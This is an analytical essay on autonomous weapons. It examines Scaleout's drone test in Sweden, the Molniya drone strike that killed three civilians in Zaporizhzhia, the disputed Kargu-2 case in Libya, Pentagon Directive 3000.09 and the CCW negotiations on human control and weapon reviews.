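Scaleout's article opens with a drone "deep in the Swedish arctic" that has no operator and no network connection. The test took place at −18°C, but in Karlskoga, roughly 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. The company later makes the narrower claim that no operator was in the loop "during target pursuit", which is consistent with a test in which people prepared the mission, started it and watched.

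According to InternetUA, BAE Systems Bofors's press release described a three-day event attended by Sweden's defence minister and about 20 start-ups and technology companies, but did not mention the strike. The omission is no reason to doubt that the strike took place, but the only public accounts of it are a company's promotional article and some press reports.

Scaleout reports that its software located targets to within one or two metres and kept following them when they moved or briefly disappeared from view. These are good results for a small drone in fog, but they measure how accurately the software located objects, not whether it recognised them correctly. Scaleout doesn't report the number of flights, misses or false alarms.

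One successful attack is very weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of only 5 per cent. Any unpublished attempts would strengthen or weaken that evidence, depending on whether they succeeded.

The test also shows little about false alarms, the most serious kind of mistake, because a test range has no school buses, ambulances or farmers' lorries unless the organisers bring them. Nobody has reported that the organisers added civilian vehicles or decoys.

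The pilot's presence is also hard to interpret. A pilot who did not intervene may have checked the drone's choice and agreed with it, or may have just let the demonstration run. We would have learned more about human oversight if the organisers had arranged for the drone to choose wrongly and measured whether the pilot noticed in time.

### How a machine ranks targets

Scaleout says its software scores every detected object and attacks the one with the highest score. People can set the criteria for each mission, so someone decides beforehand how much each factor counts, as with the route planners.

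Suppose mission planners give a missile launcher a value of 10 and an engineering vehicle a value of 4, and the software multiplies each value by its confidence in the identification. Its confidence is 95 per cent that one object is an engineering vehicle and 45 per cent that a shape under a net is a launcher. The vehicle scores 3.8 and the shape scores 4.5, so the drone attacks the shape, even though the software estimates that it is probably not a launcher. These numbers are invented, and Scaleout has not said that its software works in exactly this way.

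A minimum confidence level for any attack would prevent that result, but confidence scores can be badly wrong. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration, possibly a different one, in which the screen showed a vehicle type and a score of 89 per cent before the drone fired automatically. Even if that score were an accurate probability, a drone that always fired at 89 per cent would misidentify its target about once in nine attacks.

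Ranking objects by their value as targets also doesn't show whether attacking any of them would be lawful. One object always comes first, even when a careful officer would attack none of them. Scaleout says that candidates differ in the type of object, the number of sightings and the software's confidence. It does not mention people near the target, so the score may leave out the harm to civilians that a commander must weigh under the rule of proportionality.

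Scaleout says the drone can switch to a more valuable target if one appears during the mission. A supervising pilot who has already checked that the first vehicle stands alone in a field might then have to assess the second from the beginning, perhaps with only a few seconds left.

### Software that changes after the test

Scaleout concedes that camouflage, unfamiliar terrain and new kinds of target will make its software less accurate over time. To correct this, it plans to send frequent updates to single drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention". Andreas Hellander, the company's chief executive, warned in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that systems without updates risk losing relevance when armed forces need them most. 24 Канал reports that the company can adapt software trained for the desert for use in a town within a day.

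Quick updates would be useful against an enemy that changes the appearance of its vehicles every few weeks. They would also let developers correct a dangerous error as soon as somebody found it. But an update may cause new false alarms, and nobody would know without retesting the software.

The January flight is therefore evidence only about the software version that flew in January. If a battalion's drones receive a new version every day, either someone tests each one or soldiers use an untested version. A single successful demonstration could easily lead them to trust the software more than they should.

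### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them hit the wall of a nearby block of flats and exploded close to people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its final target by itself. Its sources were Ukrainian air defence officers, drone experts and the investigators who had examined the wreckage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike".

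The drone was a Molniya, a small winged model that Russia produces in large numbers. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), its operators had directed it to a particular petrol station, and its software was meant to pick the exact object to hit during the final approach. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks.

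The drone hit the building before it could reach the tanks, so the deaths may have had little to do with the software's choice of target. A piloted drone, or one that flies blindly to a fixed point, can also hit a wall. If the investigators are right about how the Molniya worked, the most direct cause of the deaths was poor flying in a built-up area. The operators had also sent an experimental drone to a target beside people's homes.

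This complicates the claim that a machine decided to kill these three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting caused civilian deaths. She described the drone's equipment and the result, but did not say that the software selected the people who died.

### Choosing a petrol station or choosing a tank

"Fully autonomous" may also exaggerate how much the software decided. According to The Insider, people chose the petrol station and the software chose a tank inside it. If the station counts as the target, the tank is only the point of impact. The weapon then resembles a missile that homes in on the engine of a ship chosen by its operators, and it would not be autonomous under the ICRC's test. Under the American definition, the tanks might count as a "specific target group".

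ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* states that the computer, not a person, decided to strike the petrol station. If so, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon under either definition. Accounts that describe the method in more detail say operators chose the station, so that is more likely, but all of these accounts depend on what the same Ukrainian sources told one newspaper.

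No account explains what the drone would have done if it had seen a propane tank before it reached the station. Restaurants, workshops and private houses have such tanks too. If the software could attack only within the boundary of one petrol station, people had largely decided what it would hit. But if it could attack the first matching object along the way, they had released a weapon over a city without knowing whose tank it would hit.

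### What investigators found

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the investigators' reasons for thinking that the drones worked without an operator. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found small computers made by the American company Nvidia. One held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

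Each finding rules out some explanations and leaves others open. The table compares four ways in which the drone could have worked.

| How the drone might have worked | No antenna and no radio signal | Stored pictures of the terrain | Software that recognises propane tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot steered it by radio | Rules this out | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| It flew to a fixed point that people had set | Fits | Fits | Unnecessary |
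| People chose the petrol station and software chose the tank | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Software chose the petrol station as well | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The silent radio is good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone by radio when it hit the wall. Some drones in this war are steered through a trailing optical cable, which needs no antenna, but investigators would probably have noticed a cable. Radio silence does not show that the drone was choosing its own target, because a drone flying to a fixed point is silent too.

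The code is much stronger evidence, because developers have little reason to make a drone recognise propane tanks if it will only fly to a point on a map. But the code shows only what the drone could do. The crew may have switched the function off for that flight, or the drone may have hit the wall before detecting a tank. The surviving records might settle this if the computer stored what it detected, but nobody has said whether it did.

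It is also unclear which wreckage the evidence comes from. Meduza attributes the readable computer to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, and Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered computers from this attack and intact test drones, but The Insider writes that the computers came from other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two wrecks, each with its computer, but the newspaper published no picture of the wreckage from the attack that killed the three people.

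If the code came from a different drone, the argument also depends on the drones being alike. This is plausible for a group launched together, and before 6 July Ukraine had found wrecks with a camera, a computer and no antenna. It is less certain during a trial. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and testers often vary a weapon's equipment or settings between flights to compare results.

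The investigators are more confident. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target. They have seen code that outsiders have not. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in drawing attention to Western electronics in Russian weapons, so it could strengthen its case considerably by letting independent experts examine the computer and the wreckage it came from.

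Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing software that selects targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks had been reported. The Ukrainian drones may have killed nobody, or investigators in Crimea may not have had the same access or reasons to publish.

### The replies from Nvidia and Russia

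Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its product, a computer for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. The company said it does not sell the product in Russia, but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely and that it cannot trace each unit after the sale.

This confirms part of the Ukrainian account, because the manufacturer has no reason to invent a connection with the attack, but it does not show how the drone used the computer. The same product could help a drone navigate, follow a vehicle that a pilot had marked, or choose a target, and only the last would remove the person from the decision.

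Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any reply from the Russian government. Russia could say who chose the petrol station, what limits the crew had set and why it considered the station a lawful target. Until it does, the public has only the opposing side's reconstruction of the decision.

### The test and the attack compared

The two drones seem to be the same class of weapon, and their software may have done similar things, but people used them under very different conditions.

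| | Swedish test | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | Limits that people had set with a map | Apparently one petrol station, though the exact limits are unknown |
| Civilians nearby | Presumably none near the target | People at the petrol station and around the flats |
| Ability to abort | A working radio link and a pilot on standby | Apparently none after launch |
| Who is responsible | The organisers of the test, whose names are public | Russian commanders, operators and developers, whom no one has publicly named |

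If operators did choose the petrol station, the Swedish software had more autonomy than the Russian software. It compared different vehicles across part of a test range, while the Molniya only had to find a tank at a place people had chosen. The Molniya still killed three people, so a weapon's autonomy is a poor measure of its danger unless one also knows where people send it.

The choice of target still matters. If someone had released the Swedish drone over Zaporizhzhia with the same freedom, it might have attacked a fire engine that resembled a military vehicle. A test on an empty range cannot rule this out. Equally, a Molniya on that range would probably have hit a shed or a snowbank and harmed nobody.

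If the drone had had a radio link, a person watching its video might have seen people sheltering beside the flats and turned it away. But the operators had already chosen a petrol station in a city, so they might have let it continue. An abort command protects civilians only if the person who can send it wants to protect them and has time to act.

Without a link to the drone, an attacker who does want to spare civilians has to take much more care over the decision before launch, because nobody can change it if a queue of cars forms at the station while the drone is on its way. A Harpy presents the same problem, but here far more people are moving about.

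### Who answers for the three deaths

Legally, the operators cannot blame the software. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if, for instance, army vehicles refuel there and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If this station served only civilians, deliberately attacking it was unlawful, whether a person or a program chose the target.

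Even if the station was a lawful target, the commander had to consider the danger to people around it, including the risk that the drone would miss. Ukraine says some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode and landed largely intact, so whoever ran the trials had reason to know they were unreliable. A commander who sends an unreliable drone between blocks of flats can reasonably foresee that it may hit one.

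The developers also took part in the decision, because they trained the software to find propane tanks and so determined months earlier what it would aim at in places they had never seen. Even if they didn't know that anyone would send it to this petrol station, they must have known that such tanks usually stand close to people. Whether they are criminally responsible would depend on what they knew and intended, which no one can determine from the wreckage.

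Responsibility would be harder to assign if the software had chosen the petrol station. The crew could say that they had sent the drone against a military target elsewhere, the developers could reply that the crew had set its limits too wide, and both might be telling the truth. But the commander would still have exposed the city to the drone by accepting a weapon with such loose limits.

Uncertainty about autonomy can also help a guilty crew. If the crew attacked the petrol station deliberately, they could claim that the software had picked it by mistake, and a prosecutor would have to disprove this. A side can also exploit this uncertainty to accuse its enemy of using uncontrolled machines.

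### The disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya

In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya described fighting there in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down the soldiers and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors.

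The panel added that the weapons' users had programmed them to attack without a data connection to the operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers soon reported that a drone might have attacked people on its own for the first time.

But the panel described only the Kargu-2's ability to choose a target. It did not describe any particular strike in which one had done so, or say that one had killed anybody in this way. It wrote that drones "or" autonomous weapons had attacked the convoys, without establishing which. It also said that they had engaged the soldiers "remotely", which might suggest an operator.

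The manufacturer, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had good reason to say this after the report caused alarm, and good reason to advertise the drone's machine learning to customers before then, so neither the denial nor the advertising establishes what a crew did in Libya.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much stronger. A Kargu-2 can communicate with an operator, so its wreckage doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target. The Molniyas reportedly had no means of communicating, and investigators say they read the code. They still have to show that the drone that killed the three people was running that code, but they can at least rule out a pilot controlling it by radio.

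A weapon that never allows human control leaves fairly clear evidence of that. But after an attack by a weapon that can operate with or without human control, investigators might find an antenna, a camera and recognition software and still be unable to say whether anyone had approved the target.

Video filmed from outside the drone seldom shows whether a person approved an attack, as with the Harop strikes in Nagorno-Karabakh. Radio recordings, if any exist, could show whether the drone was in contact with someone, but a signal might carry only the drone's position. Even a recording of the operator's screen could be ambiguous, since a person may watch an attack without having approved it. The force that launched the drone probably has the best records but is also the least likely to want to publish unfavourable ones.

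The Ukrainian investigators were also lucky that the Molniya's makers had not encrypted its code, since they could not have read it otherwise. If the makers encrypt the next version, investigators may be able to tell from similar wreckage that nobody was steering the drone, but learn very little about what it was searching for.

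## The American approval rules: Directive 3000.09

The United States tries to settle how people will control an autonomous weapon before it enters service. Its rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was the first major revision, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original.

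The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator, so it does not require a person to approve every strike, although many people believe it does. Nor does it ban autonomous weapons, another common misconception. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

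### What the directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that the people who use them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when attacking. It does not define "appropriate", and the judgement need not come just before the strike. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of vehicle to attack may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody sees the target before the drone hits it.

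Some vagueness is reasonable. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone may search for hours, so a single fixed rule would suit at least one of them badly. But vague wording also lets officials approve what they already want. Small Wars Journal quotes one expert, Tsotniashvili, as saying that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

The armed services must also test each weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get input from an operator.

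Lawyers then examine whether the weapon complies with the law of war. The United States has carried out such reviews since 1974. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), the lawyers assess whether armed forces could lawfully use the weapon. A drone that hunts launchers could pass because attacks in an empty desert would be lawful, even if many attacks near a village would not.

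Most autonomous weapons need one approval from three senior officials before formal development and another before they enter service. The first comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

### Exemptions and the waiver

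Four groups of weapons do not need this senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves;
- weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other crewless vehicles, again by attacking only equipment;
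- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

These weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgement. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only that review, so the service must still test the weapon and examine its legality. But a service under pressure would then be judging its own tests, without three senior officials from outside it asking to see the results. The clause sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to publish it. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of waivers,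 recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### A launcher-hunting drone under review

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies to a valley, searches for one model of missile launcher and attacks any it finds, with no radio link after launch. Under the directive, a particular model is a type of target, not a "specific target group", so the drone is autonomous. It is not exempt, because it attacks instead of defending. Adding a radio link and an operator who could stop it would not change either conclusion.

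The Army might try to avoid the review by adding a mode in which an operator picks each launcher. That would fail as long as the autonomous mode remained, because the directive covers weapons with both modes. But the exemption depends on how the weapon is "intended" to function. If the Army declared that it intended only the operator's mode, the drone might escape review even though its software could still pick launchers itself. A group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on such cases, but only if asked.

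If the Army submits the drone, it can build and fly early prototypes first, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. The three officials then check the design and the test plans. They need test results before the drone enters service. The table gives the main requirements, the evidence a careful reviewer would probably want for this drone, and the questions the directive's wording doesn't settle.

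| Requirement | Evidence for the launcher drone | What reviewers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Who sets the area, time and target type, and what they know about civilians there | How much judgement is "appropriate" |
| Limits of time and area | Flights in which the drone reaches a boundary or runs out of time and stops | How large an area and how long a search to allow |
| Risk to other people and objects | False-alarm rates among lorries, tankers and farm vehicles | How many wrong attacks are acceptable |
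| Realistic testing | Trials with decoys, nets, bad weather and false satellite signals | How closely the trials must resemble a war |
| Trained operators | Exercises in which crews refuse unsuitable missions | How well crews must understand the software's limits |
| Legal review | The places and conditions in which attacks could be lawful | Which limits on use to attach |

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended, but it gives no figure for an acceptable error rate. The Arms Control Association counted six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the 2023 text and none in the original. The association sees this as a sign that the revision both tightened the requirements and showed developers how to get approval.

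The level of confidence that counts as sufficient greatly affects how many false alarms are possible. In the earlier example of a valley with 2,000 other vehicles, a drone that had encountered 300 harmless vehicles in tests without an error might raise up to 20 false alarms, compared with up to 2 if it had encountered 3,000. A reviewer could accept either test without breaking the directive.

Reviewers also can't insist on zero risk. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is reasonable, since the only way to avoid every mistake is never to attack. But it allows officials who value the mission highly to accept more mistakes, and the people most likely to suffer from them take no part in the review.

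The Army would need a new review of the drone if officials decided that the setting, the software, the targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures had changed substantially. For example, they might approve it for an empty desert but require another review before the Army used it at the edge of a city. Scaleout's plans for frequent updates suggest that weekly versions may become normal. Even if no version differed substantially from the one before, the last of the year's 52 could behave very differently from the first. To notice such gradual change, reviewers would have to compare each version with the one they approved rather than with the previous one.

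Outsiders know little about how officials use this discretion. Before the 2023 revision, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full review, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The services may have had no weapon that needed it, or they may have kept an operator in their designs to avoid it, in which case the directive influenced them without a review. The Pentagon later refused to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so the public cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

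### Whether the rules changed in 2026

The Pentagon had not published a new version of the directive by early December 2026, although the White House had ordered one in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review of the directive every year. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still treated the senior review as in force.

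Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had earlier warned that a Pentagon memo on AI from January had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. That seems too strong. The White House ordered an update of the directive five months after the memo, which would be odd if the memo had already replaced the directive's central rule. A Pentagon official was also still citing the directive to NOTUS in June. But the memo tells everyone to hurry, which can change how officials apply a vague rule even if its wording stays the same.

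A classified annex was also due within the same 90 days under the June memorandum. Its contents are unknown, so the published directive may not cover all of current policy.

Congress could make the rules harder to change by writing them into law, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but would need Congress to change a law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasised human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

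### The dispute over what counts as the weapon

The order to update the directive started an argument about its definitions. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone, while the decision to attack is moving into software that commands many drones at once.

Suppose a program at a headquarters combines satellite images with drone video, picks out 40 launchers and sends the position of each to a different drone, which only has to fly there. No person has chosen the targets, but an inspector who looked only at the drones would find nothing autonomous about them. Bondar and Mande would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any "agent", in a munition or in the software that directs it, that can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

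They are right about a program like this one. The current directive may already cover it, because a drone counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected its target. But the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a service could claim that this exclusion applies to its headquarters software. A sentence clearly stating that the directive covers such software would rule out that claim.

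Bondar and Mande go much further and want the directive to cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include software that only recommends targets to an officer, and perhaps software that decides which unit gets ammunition first. If all of it needed senior approval, the three officials who give it would have less time to review weapons that choose their own targets.

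Just Security prefers clearer definitions to an overhaul of the policy. These would help in cases such as the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, where the directive leaves unclear whether the operator still counts as having chosen the targets.

A better definition would still leave open how carefully a person has to check the targets. An officer who approves all 40 launchers in one minute spends 1.5 seconds on each. The directive sets no minimum time or amount of checking, so the officer has arguably "selected" them, which would make the drones semi-autonomous. The drones would still have to allow appropriate human judgement, but the senior officials who could ask whether 1.5 seconds was enough would not review them.

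### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also changing who develops and uses these weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top headquarters that direct American forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

The command's planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, Vincent reports. Congress must authorise such a command, but the planners write in their memo of 30 November that, without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Some of the command's work could therefore begin without a vote.

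Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which presumably means it could develop and buy equipment as the Army and Navy do. The directive requires the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to test autonomous weapons, arrange their legal review and submit them for approval. Other combatant commanders' duties mainly concern how they use weapons. The directive would bind the new command, but unless the update lists it among the developers, it would be less clear who had to test the weapons it built and submit them for approval.

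The command will also be under pressure to move quickly. According to the memo, its mission is to help "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing drone organisation that Bondar and Mande see as the command's natural core, began in late 2025 with $225 million. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much.

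### Cuts to the test office

In 2025, the year before the White House ordered the directive updated, the Pentagon cut back the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the services that buy them.

The cuts did not remove any requirement from the directive. The services must test autonomous weapons whether or not the office oversees them. The office approves test plans only for major programmes and others that it oversees, so it might never have reviewed the plans for some cheap drones anyway. If its work largely duplicated the services' own, the cuts may have little effect.

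But under the directive, after a weapon's first operational tests, this office decides what data the services must collect and how much they must retest when the software begins to behave in a new way. This matters particularly with AI, because a drone with weekly updates would need such decisions all the time. If the office has fewer people to make them, it will have to examine fewer changes or spend less time on each, and more will depend on a service that wants its drone in use.

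### Faster approval and weaker tests

The White House argues that bureaucracy has slowed the adoption of AI while competitors use autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Bondar and Mande add that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every attack. They overstate Russia's lead, writing that it already fields fully autonomous systems but also that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself. Still, a force that starts learning only when a war begins will make its early mistakes in combat.

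Faster approval can also improve safety. If soldiers discover that a drone mistakes ambulances for launchers, a slow approval process could leave them with the faulty version for months. The directive reflects this concern by requiring developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

However, the directive already allows some of what supporters want. Bondar and Mande propose experiments with autonomy during training, and the directive doesn't require the approval before fielding for exercises or experiments. The threat from enemy drones is another common reason for haste. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force rejects "slow-moving bureaucracy". But a supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base is already exempt from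 the senior review.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued against haste, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians, and that a host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also cause such an incident deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. This danger is easy to miss in ordinary tests because the software may work perfectly until someone tries to deceive it.

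Whether faster approval weakens testing depends on which part of the process gets shorter. In an invented example, approval takes twelve months, with eight spent waiting for meetings and signatures and four spent on tests with 3,000 harmless vehicles. Halving the waiting time saves four months and loses no evidence. Cutting the tests to one month saves three months but leaves time for only 750 vehicles. Even if the drone makes no errors in the tests, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, or from 2 to 8 false alarms in the valley. The Pentagon has not published how long real reviews take or where the time goes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a faster process would shorten the waiting or the testing.

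Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting paperwork will solve the main problem. Small changes to training data can alter how software behaves, and testing a new version may take longer than developing the next one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that reviewers can find faults during development, before engineers build further versions on top of them. This could save time without removing tests. But the companies would decide whether to take the advice, and an adviser who helped design a drone may find it hard to tell the reviewers that it isn't ready, so someone who did not help to build it would still have to judge the results.

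## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. The convention is a framework whose separate protocols contain the rules for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 a clear majority of the governments taking part wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but the members agreed only to draft "an instrument" whose legal status is still open.

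### Judging an attack before the target is known

Until states agree on a protocol on autonomous weapons, the general law of war applies. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, says that the duties under this law fall on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". Even if a drone strikes a radar five hours after a commander launches it, a person must have judged whether the attack meets the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

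States disagree about when a person must exercise judgement over an attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks targets. Always requiring direct control would make it unlawful to use a Harpy in its autonomous mode. If a person may sometimes exercise judgement earlier and less directly, the lawfulness of the attack depends on how well the commander foresaw it.

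Distinction is the easiest of the three rules to apply in advance, at least for radars, because the commander can choose a type of target that is always military. Proportionality is harder to apply in advance. Suppose a launcher could be at any of 40 sites in the valley. Nobody lives near 37 of them, and five people live beside each of the other three. If all the sites are equally likely and a strike on any of those three would kill all five people living there, the commander should expect about 0.4 civilian deaths per strike, which may look acceptable for such a valuable target.

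Each strike would kill either nobody or a family of five, although the average is 0.4 deaths. A commander who regards the drone's launch as the attack might judge it by this average. The ICRC holds that every possible strike must be lawful. If killing five people would be excessive, the commander would therefore have to exclude the three sites where a family could die or not launch the drone. The ICRC's reading seems better, because a pilot who saw the launcher beside a house could not justify firing by pointing to 37 empty sites elsewhere.

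The duty to call off an unlawful attack can be carried out only if someone can find out what has changed and stop the weapon. When nobody can, the commander has to rely on limits set before launch. The experts' draft would prohibit any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

### The duty to review a new weapon

Governments also have to review a weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, stresses that this review is already a legal obligation, not just good practice.

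The obligation binds only the protocol's members, which do not include the United States or Turkey. American lawyers review weapons under the Pentagon's own policy. Turkey told the expert group that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

Software updates make it hard to decide when a weapon needs another review. The draft of December 2025 called for one after any change with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word could make the rule too permissive. Without it, a drone updated weekly could need 52 reviews a year, though under the draft's wording a government that considered every update minor might conduct none.

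The experts did not settle how to handle reviews of modified weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France listed such reviews among the points missing from the experts' final report. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree when and how the reviews should take place. Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

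It is also unclear how much equipment a review has to cover. The report describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may be much broader. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and any of several drones may attack it, and these roles can change from one strike to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon might then need a review because it could contribute to an attack.

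Sari does not consider the wide approach necessarily wrong, but doubts whether states intended it. One clear advantage is that a headquarters program that picks 40 launchers and sends a drone to each would not be exempt from review merely because it carries no explosives.

### What the draft prohibits and what it restricts

The draft of December 2025 has two levels. It prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits attacks on civilians and uses with unforeseeable effects. For other autonomous weapons, states "should" take several measures:

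- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects";
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

The prohibitions largely repeat existing law. The restrictions would add more, but they use "should" rather than the stronger "must", and the draft sets no maximum area or time. A state could let a drone search a whole province for a day and still claim to have limited both the area and the time.

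The definition that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 covers any system "capable of" identifying, selecting and attacking a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript from that day, the chair explained that neither what a system was designed for nor its main function matters. If the Harop can attack without human assessment, as Bode and Watts suspect, it would be an autonomous weapon even when its crews approve every strike. A test based on capability would close the gap that the American directive leaves by relying on how officials intend a weapon to function.

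The chair also explained how the definition treats groups of targets. A weapon does not count as autonomous merely because it attacks members of a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified, but it does count if it receives only a class of targets and works out for itself which objects to attack. The American directive makes much the same distinction. But the chair was recording his understanding of the text, and a government could later argue that it had agreed only to the text.

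### Radars, launchers and command posts under these limits

The table applies the December draft to three drones that choose their own targets. The draft does not mention radars, launchers or command posts.

| Limit | Seeks radars | Seeks launchers | Seeks command posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable effects | Plausible for a specific signal in an area without civilians | Depends on false alarms among the local traffic | Very hard, because a building's appearance may not reveal its use |
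| Type of target | Military radars qualify | Launchers qualify, but lorries mistaken for them do not | A purpose-built headquarters probably qualifies, but a house is doubtful |
| Area | Away from airports and villages | Where there is little other traffic | One building whose use people have checked |
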